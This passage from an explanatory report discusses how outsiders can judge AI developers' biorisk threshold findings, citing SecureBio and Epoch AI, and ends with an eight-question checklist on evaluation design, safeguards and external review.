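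SecureBio's *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment* warns that without such arrangements, people may have to improvise. The public had recently lost access to Fable for a time, and SecureBio thinks the episode showed how little exists to help people decide such matters deliberately. It expects improvisation to be more dangerous in biology than in cybersecurity, because biological abilities are harder to observe and measure.

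### A checklist for a published finding

Most readers of a system card will never see the private evidence, but they can still learn a good deal about how firm a finding is, with some gaps. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* found that outsiders could clearly interpret the published results of only question-and-answer tests. These made up about 40% of Anthropic's biological evaluations, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's. Developers gave too little information about the other evaluations to show what a result meant.

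1. Which version of the threshold did the developer apply, and has the wording changed since its last finding?
2. Did the developer have to show that the model had crossed, or to rule it out?
3. Which result would have led to the opposite finding, and did the developer name it before testing?
4. Which stages did the tests cover, and did any test deal with production, scale-up or delivery?
5. If the finding is "not crossed", which weakness of the model does it depend on, and could a skilled user or better software make up for it?
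6. How many experts or participants took part, and did the model have enough time and freedom from refusals to do its best?
7. Which safeguards apply, what evidence shows that they work, and what would allow the developer to remove them?
8. Did anyone outside the company see the unpublished evidence and publish a conclusion that the company couldn't change?
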